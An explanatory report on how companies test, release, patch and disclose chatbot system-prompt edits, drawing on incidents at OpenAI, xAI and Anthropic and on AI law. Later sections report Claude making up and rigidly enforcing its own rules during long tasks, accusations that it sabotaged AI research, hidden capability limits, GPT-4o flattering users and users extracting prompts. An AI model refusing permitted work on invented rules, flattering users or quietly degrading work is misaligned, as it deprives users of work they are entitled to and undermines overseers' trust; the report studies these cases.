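In a gradual rollout, the company gives the new version to a small share of users, then to more users in steps. Google's engineers call the first step a canary. In Google's example, a faulty version that fails 20 per cent of requests gets 5 per cent of the traffic, so only 1 per cent of all requests fail.

For a chatbot that gives N replies a day, releasing a fault to a share s of users for t hours leads on average to

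bad replies = N × s × (t ÷ 24) × p

where p is the share of the new version's replies that are bad. If bad replies occur independently, the chance of seeing none is about e raised to the power of minus that number. Take 10 million replies a day and a fault in one reply out of 10,000.

| Release | Replies from the new version | Expected bad replies | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 16 hours | 6.7 million | 667 | practically zero |
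| 1% of users, 4 hours | 16,667 | 1.7 | 19% |
| 5% of users, 4 hours | 83,333 | 8.3 | 0.02% |
| 1% of users, 24 hours | 100,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% |

The faulty code was live on Grok for sixteen hours. A four-hour rollout to 1 per cent of users would have reduced the harm by a factor of 400, but it would have had about a one in five chance of producing no bad reply. In that case, the company would have seen no problem and released the faulty prompt to more users.

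A bad reply is also useful as a warning only if somebody notices it. If monitoring catches one bad reply in ten, the company should expect to catch one in 24 hours at 1 per cent, with a 37 per cent chance of catching none. Detection is harder still when the edit makes an existing fault more common. Suppose the old version gives a bad reply once in 20,000 times and the new one once in 10,000. In 100,000 replies, the company should expect five bad ones from the old version and ten from the new. An alarm set at ten bad replies would go off for a harmless edit about 3 per cent of the time, but would catch the bad edit only 54 per cent of the time.

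Releasing an edit to a small share of traffic for a long time is usually better than releasing it to a large share for a short time, given the same number of replies. The longer release covers more hours of the day, and the smaller share limits the damage while staff react. If they need three hours to confirm a problem and reverse the edit, it will produce one or two bad replies in that time at 1 per cent of traffic, and 125 at full release.

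Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, since overlapping changes can distort each other's results. It also warns against comparing the new version with last week's figures. If a storm cancels half of Larkfield's flights on the day of the edit, complaints will rise whichever prompt the chatbot uses. Keeping the old prompt for a control group on the same day avoids this problem. The harness should assign each conversation or user to one version, because the company can learn little about either version from a conversation that switches halfway through.

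### Soak period, alarms and rollback

A soak period is a set time during which the company observes a change before releasing it more widely. It has to be long enough for the conditions that trigger a fault to occur. Claude Code's bug of March 2026 appeared only after an idle hour and got worse over later turns, so few users in a four-hour rollout would have run into it. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update of April 2025 to everyone before the monitoring period. The rollout began on a Thursday and finished on Friday, and OpenAI then monitored the result for two days.

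Soaking slows releases. If edits go out one at a time and each soaks for three days, a company can release about two a week. Its staff will be tempted to bundle edits, which makes a fault harder to trace. For this reason, Google gives no fixed duration. A long canary is practical for a team that releases weekly, but not for one that releases 20 times a day. For prompts, a company can soak edits for several days if they change tone, length or willingness to refuse, and correct a misspelt airport name within hours.

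During the soak, alarms compare the two groups. Google recommends choosing a few measures that reflect problems users would notice, perhaps no more than a dozen. If the limits are too strict, harmless releases trigger alarms and operators begin to ignore the alarms. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails about a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Larkfield could track the share of conversations that the chatbot passes to staff, the average length of its replies, and complaints per hundred conversations. It should also specify who receives each alarm and when that person must act. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

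The last safeguard is a rollback, which is only as safe as the version it restores. When Knight's staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still used the old switch, so those servers started running Power Peg as well. Similarly, if a company has changed the model or the harness since the old prompt was live, restoring the old text creates a combination that nobody has tested. The company therefore has to save the prompt, model version, settings and harness version as one set, and practise restoring it. Keeping an old model available takes computing capacity, and even then the rollback may be slow, as it was for GPT-4o, because a hasty one can cause new problems.

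### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The most important difference is that a bad reply is often less obvious than a crash. In its example, Google mainly measures the share of requests that return an error. When Grok praised Hitler, the reply presumably arrived on time and without an error code. A chatbot company has to build its own detector for each kind of fault, so it won't have one for a fault it hasn't anticipated.

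Some faults even improve the measures used to judge a release. Users dislike crashes, but those in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the version of GPT-4o that flattered them. If a company widens a release whenever users' ratings hold up, a gradual rollout will only slightly delay the release of such a version to everyone.

CrowdStrike could have exposed its fault with a single test that put a real value in the 21st field. But testing a prompt gives only an estimated failure rate, and somebody has to decide how high a rate is acceptable. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda from a workshop, treats as unsolved what counts as a regression when answers vary anyway, and how much variation to allow. Until researchers settle these questions, each company has to set its own limits, such as no invented fare rules in 300 test conversations with the chatbot.

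A prompt edit is easier to reverse than a software update like CrowdStrike's, but the reversal is less complete. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but ten days passed before about 99 per cent of the affected software was back online. An operator can restore an old prompt in minutes, and the next request will use it. But the harness sends the earlier conversation along with each request, so a chatbot that has already promised a customer a refund may stand by the promise under the old prompt. Larkfield would have to close the affected conversations or remove the bad replies from them, and neither step would help a customer who has already booked another flight.

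The precedents are still useful, because most of their lessons concern people and equipment. Checking that every server has the same text works equally well for a prompt. The statistics of gradual release also apply, provided the company can recognise a bad reply.

### How teams manage prompts in practice

Most evidence on everyday practice comes from public code. Tafreshipour and colleagues managed to run prompts from before and after a change in seven projects. The model's replies changed as the developer had intended in four projects and did not change in two, although one of those two developers had added worked examples to the prompt. In the seventh, the reply changed in a way nobody had asked for. Seven projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results clearly show that developers can't assume an edit will work as intended without testing it.

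In *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, Li, Masri and colleagues (2025) examined 24,800 prompts in 92 collections on GitHub. They point out that GitHub offers automatic checks that can keep bad code out of a project, but nothing comparable for prompt quality. About a tenth of the prompts were exact duplicates, which makes it hard to know which copy to correct. A spell-checker found at least one error in 55.2 per cent of all prompts and in 96.7 per cent of those written for applications.

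The last figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because longer prompts are more likely to contain at least one word that the software doesn't recognise. Prompts for applications had a median length of 475 words, compared with 46 in general collections. Technical terms and product names may account for some of the errors. Most of the collections consist of prompts for people to copy, and only 20 of the 92 serve a particular application. Li and colleagues selected collections that people had created by December 2023, when few companies had established practices for this work. The study is good evidence that public prompts lacked basic checks at that time, but not of what companies such as banks or airlines do today.

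*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* recommends giving a prompt an owner, a change history, tests that can block a release, and a way to undo changes. It describes a prompt whose changes can't be undone as "a live wire". None of these studies compares teams that follow such a procedure with teams that don't, so the case for it rests on the software precedents and on the failures it would plausibly have prevented.

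### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

After their failures, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised changes. OpenAI's promises, made in May 2025, were mostly about who can stop a launch and what users are told about it. Anthropic's, made in April 2026, were more about the steps of a release.

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a release | Problems of behaviour can block a launch, even on testers' impressions alone | No new rule on who can block |
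| Tests | Sycophancy evaluations; better offline tests and A/B tests | A broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt; ablation of its lines |
| Early use | An optional "alpha" phase for volunteers, in some cases | More staff on the public version |
| Pace | No promise of longer soaking | Soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could reduce intelligence |
| Review | Formal approval of behaviour for each launch | New tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes |
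| Information | Announcements of even subtle updates, with known limitations | Explanations on a new X account and on GitHub |

Both sets of promises fit the failures that prompted them, but each has a gap. Anthropic reserves soak periods for "any change that could trade off against intelligence". That covers the lower reasoning effort and the limit on reply length. It may not cover the change that deleted Claude's reasoning, because the designers of that change expected it to save processing without making Claude worse. A stricter rule would require a soak period for every change to what the model receives, whatever effect its author expects. OpenAI's promises concern model launches, and its post does not make clear whether they also cover a new line in the system prompt, the kind of edit OpenAI first used to address the flattery.

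Outsiders can check very little of this. Neither company promised to publish its test results or the length of its soak periods. The best evidence about Anthropic is Cat Wu's remark to Willison that the Claude Code team was adding tests. Her remark is consistent with the promise of broader tests, but it does not confirm that the team runs them on every edit.

OpenAI's promise to announce subtle updates is easier to check, because users can compare what they notice with what the company has announced. For example, on 20 August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reported that ChatGPT had used the f-word in a chat about a television series, although the writer hadn't used it himself. His colleagues had noticed the same thing, and he quickly found two Reddit threads about it. He thought the swearing had started within the last few days.

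Several people noticed a change at about the same time, which suggests that OpenAI had altered something. But the author had already written "God damn" in the conversation, so ChatGPT may have been matching his tone, and anyone who searches Reddit for a complaint about ChatGPT is likely to find one. The episode would count against OpenAI only if the company had made a change without announcing it. An outsider could get better evidence by sending ChatGPT the same few hundred questions every day, recording how often it swears, flatters or refuses, and comparing any sudden shift with OpenAI's release notes.

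### A procedure for two or three people

Larkfield can't copy most of this. With 50 conversations a day, a 1 per cent rollout would reach one customer every two days. But its staff can read every conversation, which OpenAI's can't. The following procedure needs two people, a shared file with a version history and a prompt store that can require approval.

1. The author writes three sentences: what the edit should change, what it must leave alone, and when somebody will remove or confirm it.
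2. A second person reads the whole prompt and looks for lines that the edit contradicts. Only this person can publish it. If the prompt store has no approval setting, the author simply doesn't get the password for publishing.
3. They put 60 saved questions to the old and the new version, 30 on cases where the edit could go wrong and 30 on ordinary matters. Whoever did not write the edit reads the replies.
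4. They publish on a morning early in the week, check that the live chatbot is using the approved text, and read every conversation that day. For the rest of the week they read ten a day.
5. Either of them may restore the old version at any time without asking the other. They discuss the reasons afterwards.
6. Once a month they repeat the saved questions even if they have changed nothing, because their supplier may have.

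At half a minute per test reply and a minute per conversation, this takes a little under three hours per edit. By the end of the week they will have read 110 conversations, which gives them an 89 per cent chance of seeing a fault that spoils one conversation in 50. The second person can waive steps 3 and 4 for a spelling correction, but the author can't, because authors tend to think their own edits are trivial. When one of the two is on holiday, routine edits wait or somebody from customer service steps in.

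The procedure will not catch a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000, which Larkfield would see about once in 200 days. To catch such faults, Larkfield needs a link in the chat window that lets users send a complaint, with the conversation and the prompt version attached, to a person who reads it the same day.

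## When is a quick repair through the instructions justified?

Larkfield's procedure takes a week for a routine edit. That is too slow if its chatbot has already started to invent refunds, because customers will act on the bad answers before the company releases the correction. Larkfield then needs an emergency change, an edit that a company releases under a shortened procedure because harm is already occurring.

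Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies an hour, a fault spoils 2 per cent of them, and a new line in the prompt would put half of those right. Each hour of delay allows 10,000 bad replies that the line would have prevented, so a twelve-hour review allows 120,000. But an unreviewed line might have a 10 per cent chance of spoiling another 1 per cent of replies, an average of 1,000 an hour. If somebody would notice and remove a harmful line within a day, the expected harm is 24,000 bad replies, and the company shouldn't wait for the review. If the line would stay for three weeks, the expected harm is 504,000, and the review is worth the wait as long as it would catch the problem. A fifteen-minute test makes sense either way. The delay allows 2,500 bad replies, but in the one-day case the test would prevent an average of 4,800 even if it caught only one harmful line in five.

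### OpenAI's overnight patch

OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", as OpenAI put it. On Monday they began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

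Even a single day matters at that scale, because with 500 million weekly users, ChatGPT must have had at least 71 million on an average day. Some of the replies could also do harm. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them.

OpenAI did not publish the two prompts, but Willison (2025) compared versions that an outsider had extracted from ChatGPT. The old one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to be warm but honest, and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The flattery came from training, although Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI at first blamed the system message and wrote that the company had found an "antidote". OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about vibes was not the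 cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

A patch can therefore help even when the people who wrote it misunderstood the problem. But if OpenAI had trusted the first explanation and cancelled the rollback, it would have kept a model trained to flatter, with a few sentences in the prompt to restrain it. The company also didn't publish any measurement of how much the patch helped. The new prompt dropped one instruction and added several, so outsiders can't tell which change mattered. In its account, OpenAI didn't say whether it restored the old prompt along with the old model. If it didn't, the resulting combination of model and prompt needed its own tests.

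The patch was still reasonable because it took effect immediately and OpenAI had a more reliable fix ready for the next day.

### Grok 4 and the limits of prompt editing

xAI had no such remedy in July 2025. Its new model, Grok 4, was running searches for Musk's opinions and for its own surname. Nothing in the published prompt asked for them, so xAI had no faulty line to delete. Going back to Grok 3 would have meant withdrawing a model it had launched only days before.

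By 13 July xAI had added a developer's comment to the prompt. According to The Decoder, it said that copying Musk's views was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later the company announced further changes, which Willison (2025) reproduced. One new line required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told the model not to trust outside sources, and to avoid searching, for questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

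The line about identity is much broader than the problem with the surname. Read literally, it also covers the question of what Grok posted on 8 July, since that is about Grok's behaviour. The model would have to answer from training data that may not include recent events, even if the user asked it to look up the news. xAI did not publish any test of whether this happened.

Musk himself had doubts about repairs of this kind. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, trying to keep Grok from being either too left-wing or "mechahitler". In the post, which Maginative reproduced, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the trained model underneath. He was writing about Grok's political tone in general, before xAI announced the changes of 15 July, so he was not assessing those changes, and he was also promoting the next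 model. But The Decoder reports that the New York Times drew a similar conclusion from its test of Grok's prompts, taking Grok's left-leaning answers on social topics as a sign that Musk had limited control through the prompt.

In November 2025 xAI again updated the prompt to tell the model not to base answers on Musk's beliefs. Three days later, according to The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird*, the bot on X was insisting that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and funnier than the comedian Jerry Seinfeld. This doesn't prove that the July instruction had failed, because flattering Musk differs from searching for his opinions. But it suggests that xAI was still using instructions to control the model's focus on Musk four months after promising a deeper fix.

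### Goblins in Codex

A better-documented case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. Staff eventually traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of the word. In training, the reward for sounding nerdy had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit had spread to answers given without that personality.

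OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. When staff tested that model in Codex, it mentioned goblins again, so the company added an instruction to suppress the references. The instruction also bans mentions of gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*.

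This patch is a good example of a temporary repair because OpenAI knew the cause and had corrected its training process for later models. It was not an emergency change, since the goblin mentions put nobody in danger. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the patch, so anyone can run both versions and count how often each mentions creatures.

However, banning a word can backfire. In an experiment described in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a model not to use a particular word, then replaced part of its internal state with the state from a run without the ban. When the model had obeyed the ban, this replacement made the word more likely, by up to 38 percentage points, so the ban had been suppressing it. When the model had disobeyed, the word became less likely, by up to 15 points, which suggests that the ban had primed the model to use it.

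### How a patch can do harm

A patch can remove the evidence that engineers need to find the cause of a fault. OpenAI found the source of the goblins by counting mentions of them in ChatGPT's answers and comparing users who had chosen different personalities. If it had banned the word throughout ChatGPT in November 2025, too few mentions might have remained to show the pattern, and the faulty reward would have stayed in use. A company that patches a fault should first save examples of it and keep an unpatched copy of the model for experiments.

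The new line can also damage answers that were fine before. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a case similar to the Larkfield marketer's edit. A program that rewrote an agent's instructions added a sentence telling the agent to write its best estimate when it was unsure of a value, instead of leaving the cell empty. The agent's test score fell from 0.80 to 0.58. In 12 of the 13 tasks it newly failed, the correct answer included an empty cell.

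*Trace2Skill* (2026) added a series of patches to an agent's written instructions and recorded which tasks had different results. At one step, 57 tasks went from failing to passing and 21 from passing to failing. At another, 26 improved and 46 got worse. Some of these changes may have been chance, because an agent's results vary between runs, but the patches had not targeted the tasks that got worse.

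*Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) gives more favourable evidence, reporting that patches often helped when they imposed a concrete check, such as a rule for handling units in a formula. The researchers measured these gains on the same tasks they used to develop the prompts, so the result is weak evidence about side effects on other tasks. It is still a reason to write "Check the fare rule's date before quoting it" rather than "Be more careful".

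### Four emergency remedies

A prompt patch is one of several remedies. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists others, from restricting particular users or features to shutting down the model, and notes that a company can combine them. The comparison below covers the main choices for a faulty chatbot. Its entries are judgements based on the cases in earlier sections and on general engineering practice.

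| Remedy | Speed | Certainty | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Minutes for a prompt; about a day for GPT-4o's model | High, if the old version lacked the fault and the company saved all its parts | Loses improvements and may bring back old faults |
| Prompt patch | Minutes | Low until tested, because the model may not follow it every time | Can change answers on any subject |
| Narrow filter | Minutes for a simple rule | High for exact words, low for rewordings | Blocks harmless messages that contain the same words |
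| Switching the feature off | Minutes, if a switch exists | Very high for that feature | Everyone loses it, including people who rely on it |

Rollback is usually the best choice, since people have already used the old version and know its faults. But it isn't always available. A new product has no earlier version, and if a company rents its model, the supplier may have withdrawn the old one. Rollback can also be harmful. Replika could not have restored its old chatbot in Italy without defying the regulator's order, and a company that has just closed a security hole would reopen it by rolling back.

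Sometimes reverting to an earlier model would not fix the problem. When Anthropic needed to give Claude information about an export-control dispute that came after its training, earlier models would have lacked that information too, so adding a few sentences to the prompt was the natural fix.

If the harm is severe and rollback is slow, the company should switch the feature off first and work on a patch while nobody is exposed. For Larkfield, that means sending all refund questions to staff for a day while the chatbot continues to answer questions about baggage.

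### An emergency procedure

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) divides the response to a dangerous model into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The paper is about catastrophic risks, but the same division works for a bad prompt. Most of the preparation is deciding who may do what, so that nobody has to settle it during an incident.

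The company should name a few people who may declare an emergency, keep at least one of them on call at all times, and define an emergency in writing. A workable definition is that users are already being harmed and no rollback can stop the harm within an hour. Bad press and complaints from executives don't qualify. Any one of the named people may restore an old version or switch a feature off, but writing new instructions requires two people. If the second person can't be reached, the first should switch the feature off.

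The second person reads the whole prompt with the new line in place, and the two of them then run a small test through the complete harness. Sixty conversations are enough for a start:

- 20 in which the fault has appeared, to see whether the patch works;
- 20 harmless ones on nearly the same subject, to see whether it blocks too much;
- 20 ordinary ones on other subjects.

The middle group is easy to forget. *PatchBench* (2026) tested repairs that alter a model's internal activations rather than its prompt. After one repair, a Llama model's score on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.07 points, but its score on harmless requests close to the repaired fault fell by 26.3 points. At half a minute per reply, two people splitting the work can read all 60 replies in fifteen minutes. Reading twenty replies gives a 96 per cent chance of seeing a problem that affects 15 per cent of such conversations,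 but only an 18 per cent chance if it affects 1 per cent, so this test can't replace the full one.

If a service is large enough, even an emergency change should first go to a small share of users for a few minutes. In December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, were gradually releasing a fix for a serious security flaw, according to Red Hot Cyber. The fix didn't work with an internal testing tool, so they turned the tool off with a second change, which went to the whole network at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* reports that this disrupted 28 per cent of the company's web traffic for 25 minutes. Gradual release must therefore cover every change people make during an emergency, including those that seem too minor to matter.

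The patch should expire automatically, for instance after three days. In the invented example at the start of this section, that would limit the expected harm from a bad line to 72,000 replies, which is still less than the harm from waiting twelve hours for a review. But if the line expires while the faulty model is still live, the original harm will return. So the software should warn the owner a day before the deadline and switch the affected feature off if the review isn't finished in time. A senior manager may extend the deadline once, in writing.

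During those three days, staff put the line through the normal tests and approval. They also run the chatbot without the line to see whether it is still needed, and look for the cause of the original fault. If the line passes, it becomes an ordinary part of the prompt, with an owner and a date for its next check.

### Would the exception become routine?

People in a hurry will be tempted to call their edit an emergency, because prompt edits are convenient. The Decoder describes them as xAI's quick and cheap way to shift Grok's answers. A company that can always add another line to the prompt has less reason to pay for retraining.

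Forbidding exceptions would probably work worse. Somebody who sees a chatbot giving dangerous advice will look for a way around a three-day wait, and a change made that way leaves no record and gets no second reader. A better defence against misuse is to make the emergency route faster at first but more work overall. Its users save a few days, but they still have to complete the full review, explain the emergency in writing and meet a deadline or risk having their feature shut down, so the normal route is less trouble for an edit that isn't urgent.

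Larkfield should also count its emergencies. If it makes 24 edits a year and declares one or two emergencies, the exception is probably working as intended. If it declares eight, somebody who doesn't report to the people making the edits should read all eight explanations. If most describe real harm, the chatbot is breaking too often and needs better tests before release. If most describe impatience, the normal procedure may be too slow for small edits, and Larkfield should shorten it for those rather than loosen the definition of an emergency. Neither remedy will help if the founder can declare an emergency whenever he likes, so the written conditions must apply to him too.

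## Do published prompts and legal duties catch what companies miss?

The procedures described so far depend on the company that makes the edit, and a company can skip its own rules. If it publishes the instructions, people outside the company can read them and sometimes catch what it missed. A law can also require the company to test, document or report a change.

### Who publishes prompts

In 2024 users complained that Claude had become less capable. Alex Albert of Anthropic replied that the company had made "no changes to the 3.5 Sonnet model or inference pipeline", according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* (2024). He did not mention the system prompt, which can also make a chatbot seem worse. Anthropic had by then started publishing the prompts for its Claude apps, so users could check them for changes. Around the same time, OpenAI released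 a new variant of GPT-4o and could say only that users "tend to prefer" it, because the company had no good way to describe how the answers had changed. OpenAI has since promised to announce even small updates.

| Company | What it publishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated system prompts for the Claude apps | The versions that some chats use instead |
| xAI | Grok's prompts on GitHub, with a history of changes | In July 2025, the old instructions that a code update had appended |
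| OpenAI | Its Model Spec, and the instructions for Codex | ChatGPT's system prompt, which outsiders know mainly from extracted copies |

Most other companies publish much less, so researchers who study prompts have to rely mainly on leaked text.

Companies usually publish a prompt when they release it or afterward, so publication can shorten a failure but can't prevent the first bad replies. It works best for edits a company makes openly. In February 2025, users discovered Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump by getting the bot to output it. They might have found it sooner in a public file, but an employee who edits the live prompt without asking anyone may not update the public copy. Code can also change what the model receives without changing the public file, as it did in July 2025.

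An outside auditor could close this gap by comparing fingerprints, the short codes that identify each version of a text. The company would give the auditor the fingerprint of every approved prompt. The auditor would draw replies at random from the company's logs and check whether the fingerprint of the prompt behind each one matches an approved one. If 5 per cent of the traffic ran on unapproved text, checking 59 replies would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch. The auditor would not need to read any conversations. But the company's software writes the logs, so the auditor would also have to check that the software records the full text the model receives.

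### Manipulation and trade secrets

One of the two main reasons companies keep prompts private is that a person who knows the exact wording of a rule can write a request that falls just outside it. That risk is real, but secrecy offers limited protection because people extract prompts anyway. Secrecy is more useful for rules that detect misuse than for rules about tone, politics or sources. A company could disclose only that its misuse rules exist and publish the others in full. Both of Grok's political edits in early 2025 would then have been public.

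Publishing a prompt also lets competitors copy it in seconds. Anthropic and xAI evidently accept this, since their products depend far more on the model than on the prompt. A start-up that rents its model has more to lose, because the prompt may be most of what it has built. It could show the prompt to an auditor or a regulator in confidence, but then the prompt wouldn't be checked by thousands of curious users like those who have found most of Grok's faults.

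### Two days of hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. In one paragraph, Anthropic said it planned to make Claude less effective on requests about frontier AI development, such as how to build the systems that train large models. It would do this through "prompt modification", by steering the model's internal activations, or by adding a small amount of further training. These limits would "not be visible to the user" (original wording preserved in Willison, 2026).

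In the first of these methods, the harness edits the model's instructions for selected requests only. A user who read the published prompt for the Claude apps would not have found the edit. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. At that rate, a tester would have to send roughly 10,000 ordinary requests to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting an affected one, and would then have to recognise that the answer was worse than it should be. The share of affected requests could have been much higher for a laboratory that trains large models.

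Anthropic had disclosed the policy on the day of the release, but not prominently. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the launch blog post left this category out. Researchers still found the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage".

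A day after the release, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that it would make the limits visible. Affected requests would now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice each time. In the explanation Willison quotes, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which the company said let it release the model quickly with few false alarms. This is a serious version of the argument about manipulation, but it addresses only the harm of blocking too many requests and leaves out the harm to a researcher who acts on a bad answer that Claude could have improved.

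Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records the switch in a changelog dated 11 June and confirms in a later passage that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It no longer contains the original paragraph, so outside copies such as Willison's are valuable.

Critics disagreed about how much the reversal had solved. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the concealment a serious mistake but accepts that Anthropic may keep others from using its best model to build competing ones. Willison wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

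The episode is the best evidence that disclosure can correct a company's decision, because outsiders got this one corrected within two days. The correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to write the paragraph. If the company had left it out, users would have seen only the somewhat worse answers.

### Later suspicions of sabotage

In late November 2026, users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder, claimed it did so "at every stage" of AI research. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese report, Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work or was degrading its answers about AI research while the model ran. He admitted that Anthropic had degraded such answers for the first two days after Fable 5's release, and called this a mistake. He also confirmed that Anthropic had limited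 the AI research abilities of a later model, Fable 5.2. In his view, this made the model less capable but did not make it secretly sabotage anyone's work.

Arbus attributed much of the behaviour to excessive caution. He said that during long tasks Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made up, and that this also happens in Opus 5.5, which did not get the training changes made to Fable 5.2. One complaint fits that explanation. Jake Kozloski, who runs a matchmaking company, published logs in which Claude apparently blocked an engineer's attempt to match people by ethnicity and skin colour. That looks more like an ethical objection Claude should have raised openly than a plan to protect Anthropic from competitors.

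Other complaints relied on Claude's answers when users confronted it. El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos* cites Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, who objected that asking a model proves nothing because a chatbot will usually apologise whether or not it did anything wrong. He also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI.

The accusations are weakly supported, but the suspicion behind them is understandable. Before June 2026, a user who got a poor answer about training a model had little reason to suspect a hidden rule, but after that Anthropic's word was no longer enough. The company could offer better evidence by letting outsiders give Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same tasks, half in AI research and half in equally hard programming of other kinds. If Fable 5.2 did much worse only on the research tasks, graders who didn't know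 which model had done the work could check whether it had openly failed or had left errors in work it presented as finished.

### What the AI laws require

None of the three AI laws most often discussed requires a company to test a chatbot just because someone edited its instructions. Each has a threshold that an ordinary edit doesn't meet.

The strictest product rules in the EU's AI Act cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A company that sells such a product must repeat its official assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or alters the product's purpose. A new line instructing a recruitment bot to prefer graduates of certain universities could qualify. However, the high-risk rules do not apply yet, and they would not cover an airline's customer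 assistant. Larkfield's main duty under the Act is to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, and an edit to the refund rules doesn't affect that duty.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer then has separate duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A prompt edit involves no training, so it can't push a model over this threshold or make Larkfield the legal provider of the model it rents. The European Commission's guidelines set the indicative threshold for becoming the provider at further training that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

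The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to covering prompts. Developers who sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers, including the system prompt. They must update the report if something has "materially undermined" their reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and at least every six months for their most capable models. The code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The limit on Claude Code's replies falls far short of these risks. Grok's "white genocide" edit is a harder case because it put a political message in front of a large audience. But the replies stopped within hours, so an updated report would have come too late to help.

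An edit can still lead to a report if it causes harm. Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code gives a developer 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define this phrase, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a model has changed enough to require disclosure. A company could decide that major prompt edits count, or that only retraining does.

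SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Most of these involve death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its duties for releases and incidents do not yet apply in December 2026. The amended act closely follows California's definitions but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

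Many harmful edits fall below these thresholds. When Anthropic tested Fable 5, it found that some of the model's answers to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely corrected this with new text in the system prompt for claude.ai. Removing that text could put vulnerable people at risk, yet SB 53 would not require Anthropic to test or announce the edit unless the company's own framework did. Businesses that use the model through the API have to write such text themselves.

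There is a good argument for high reporting thresholds. If every edit required a filing, authorities would receive thousands of notices about spelling and tone, and companies would hesitate to correct dangerous answers. A narrower duty would require companies to keep a dated record of every edit and its tests, and hand it over after a serious complaint.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

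American rules for medical devices offer another approach. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in 2022, it can ask the FDA to approve a range of future changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's guidance on AI devices, published in its final form in December 2024, describes three parts:

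- a list of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes could affect one another.

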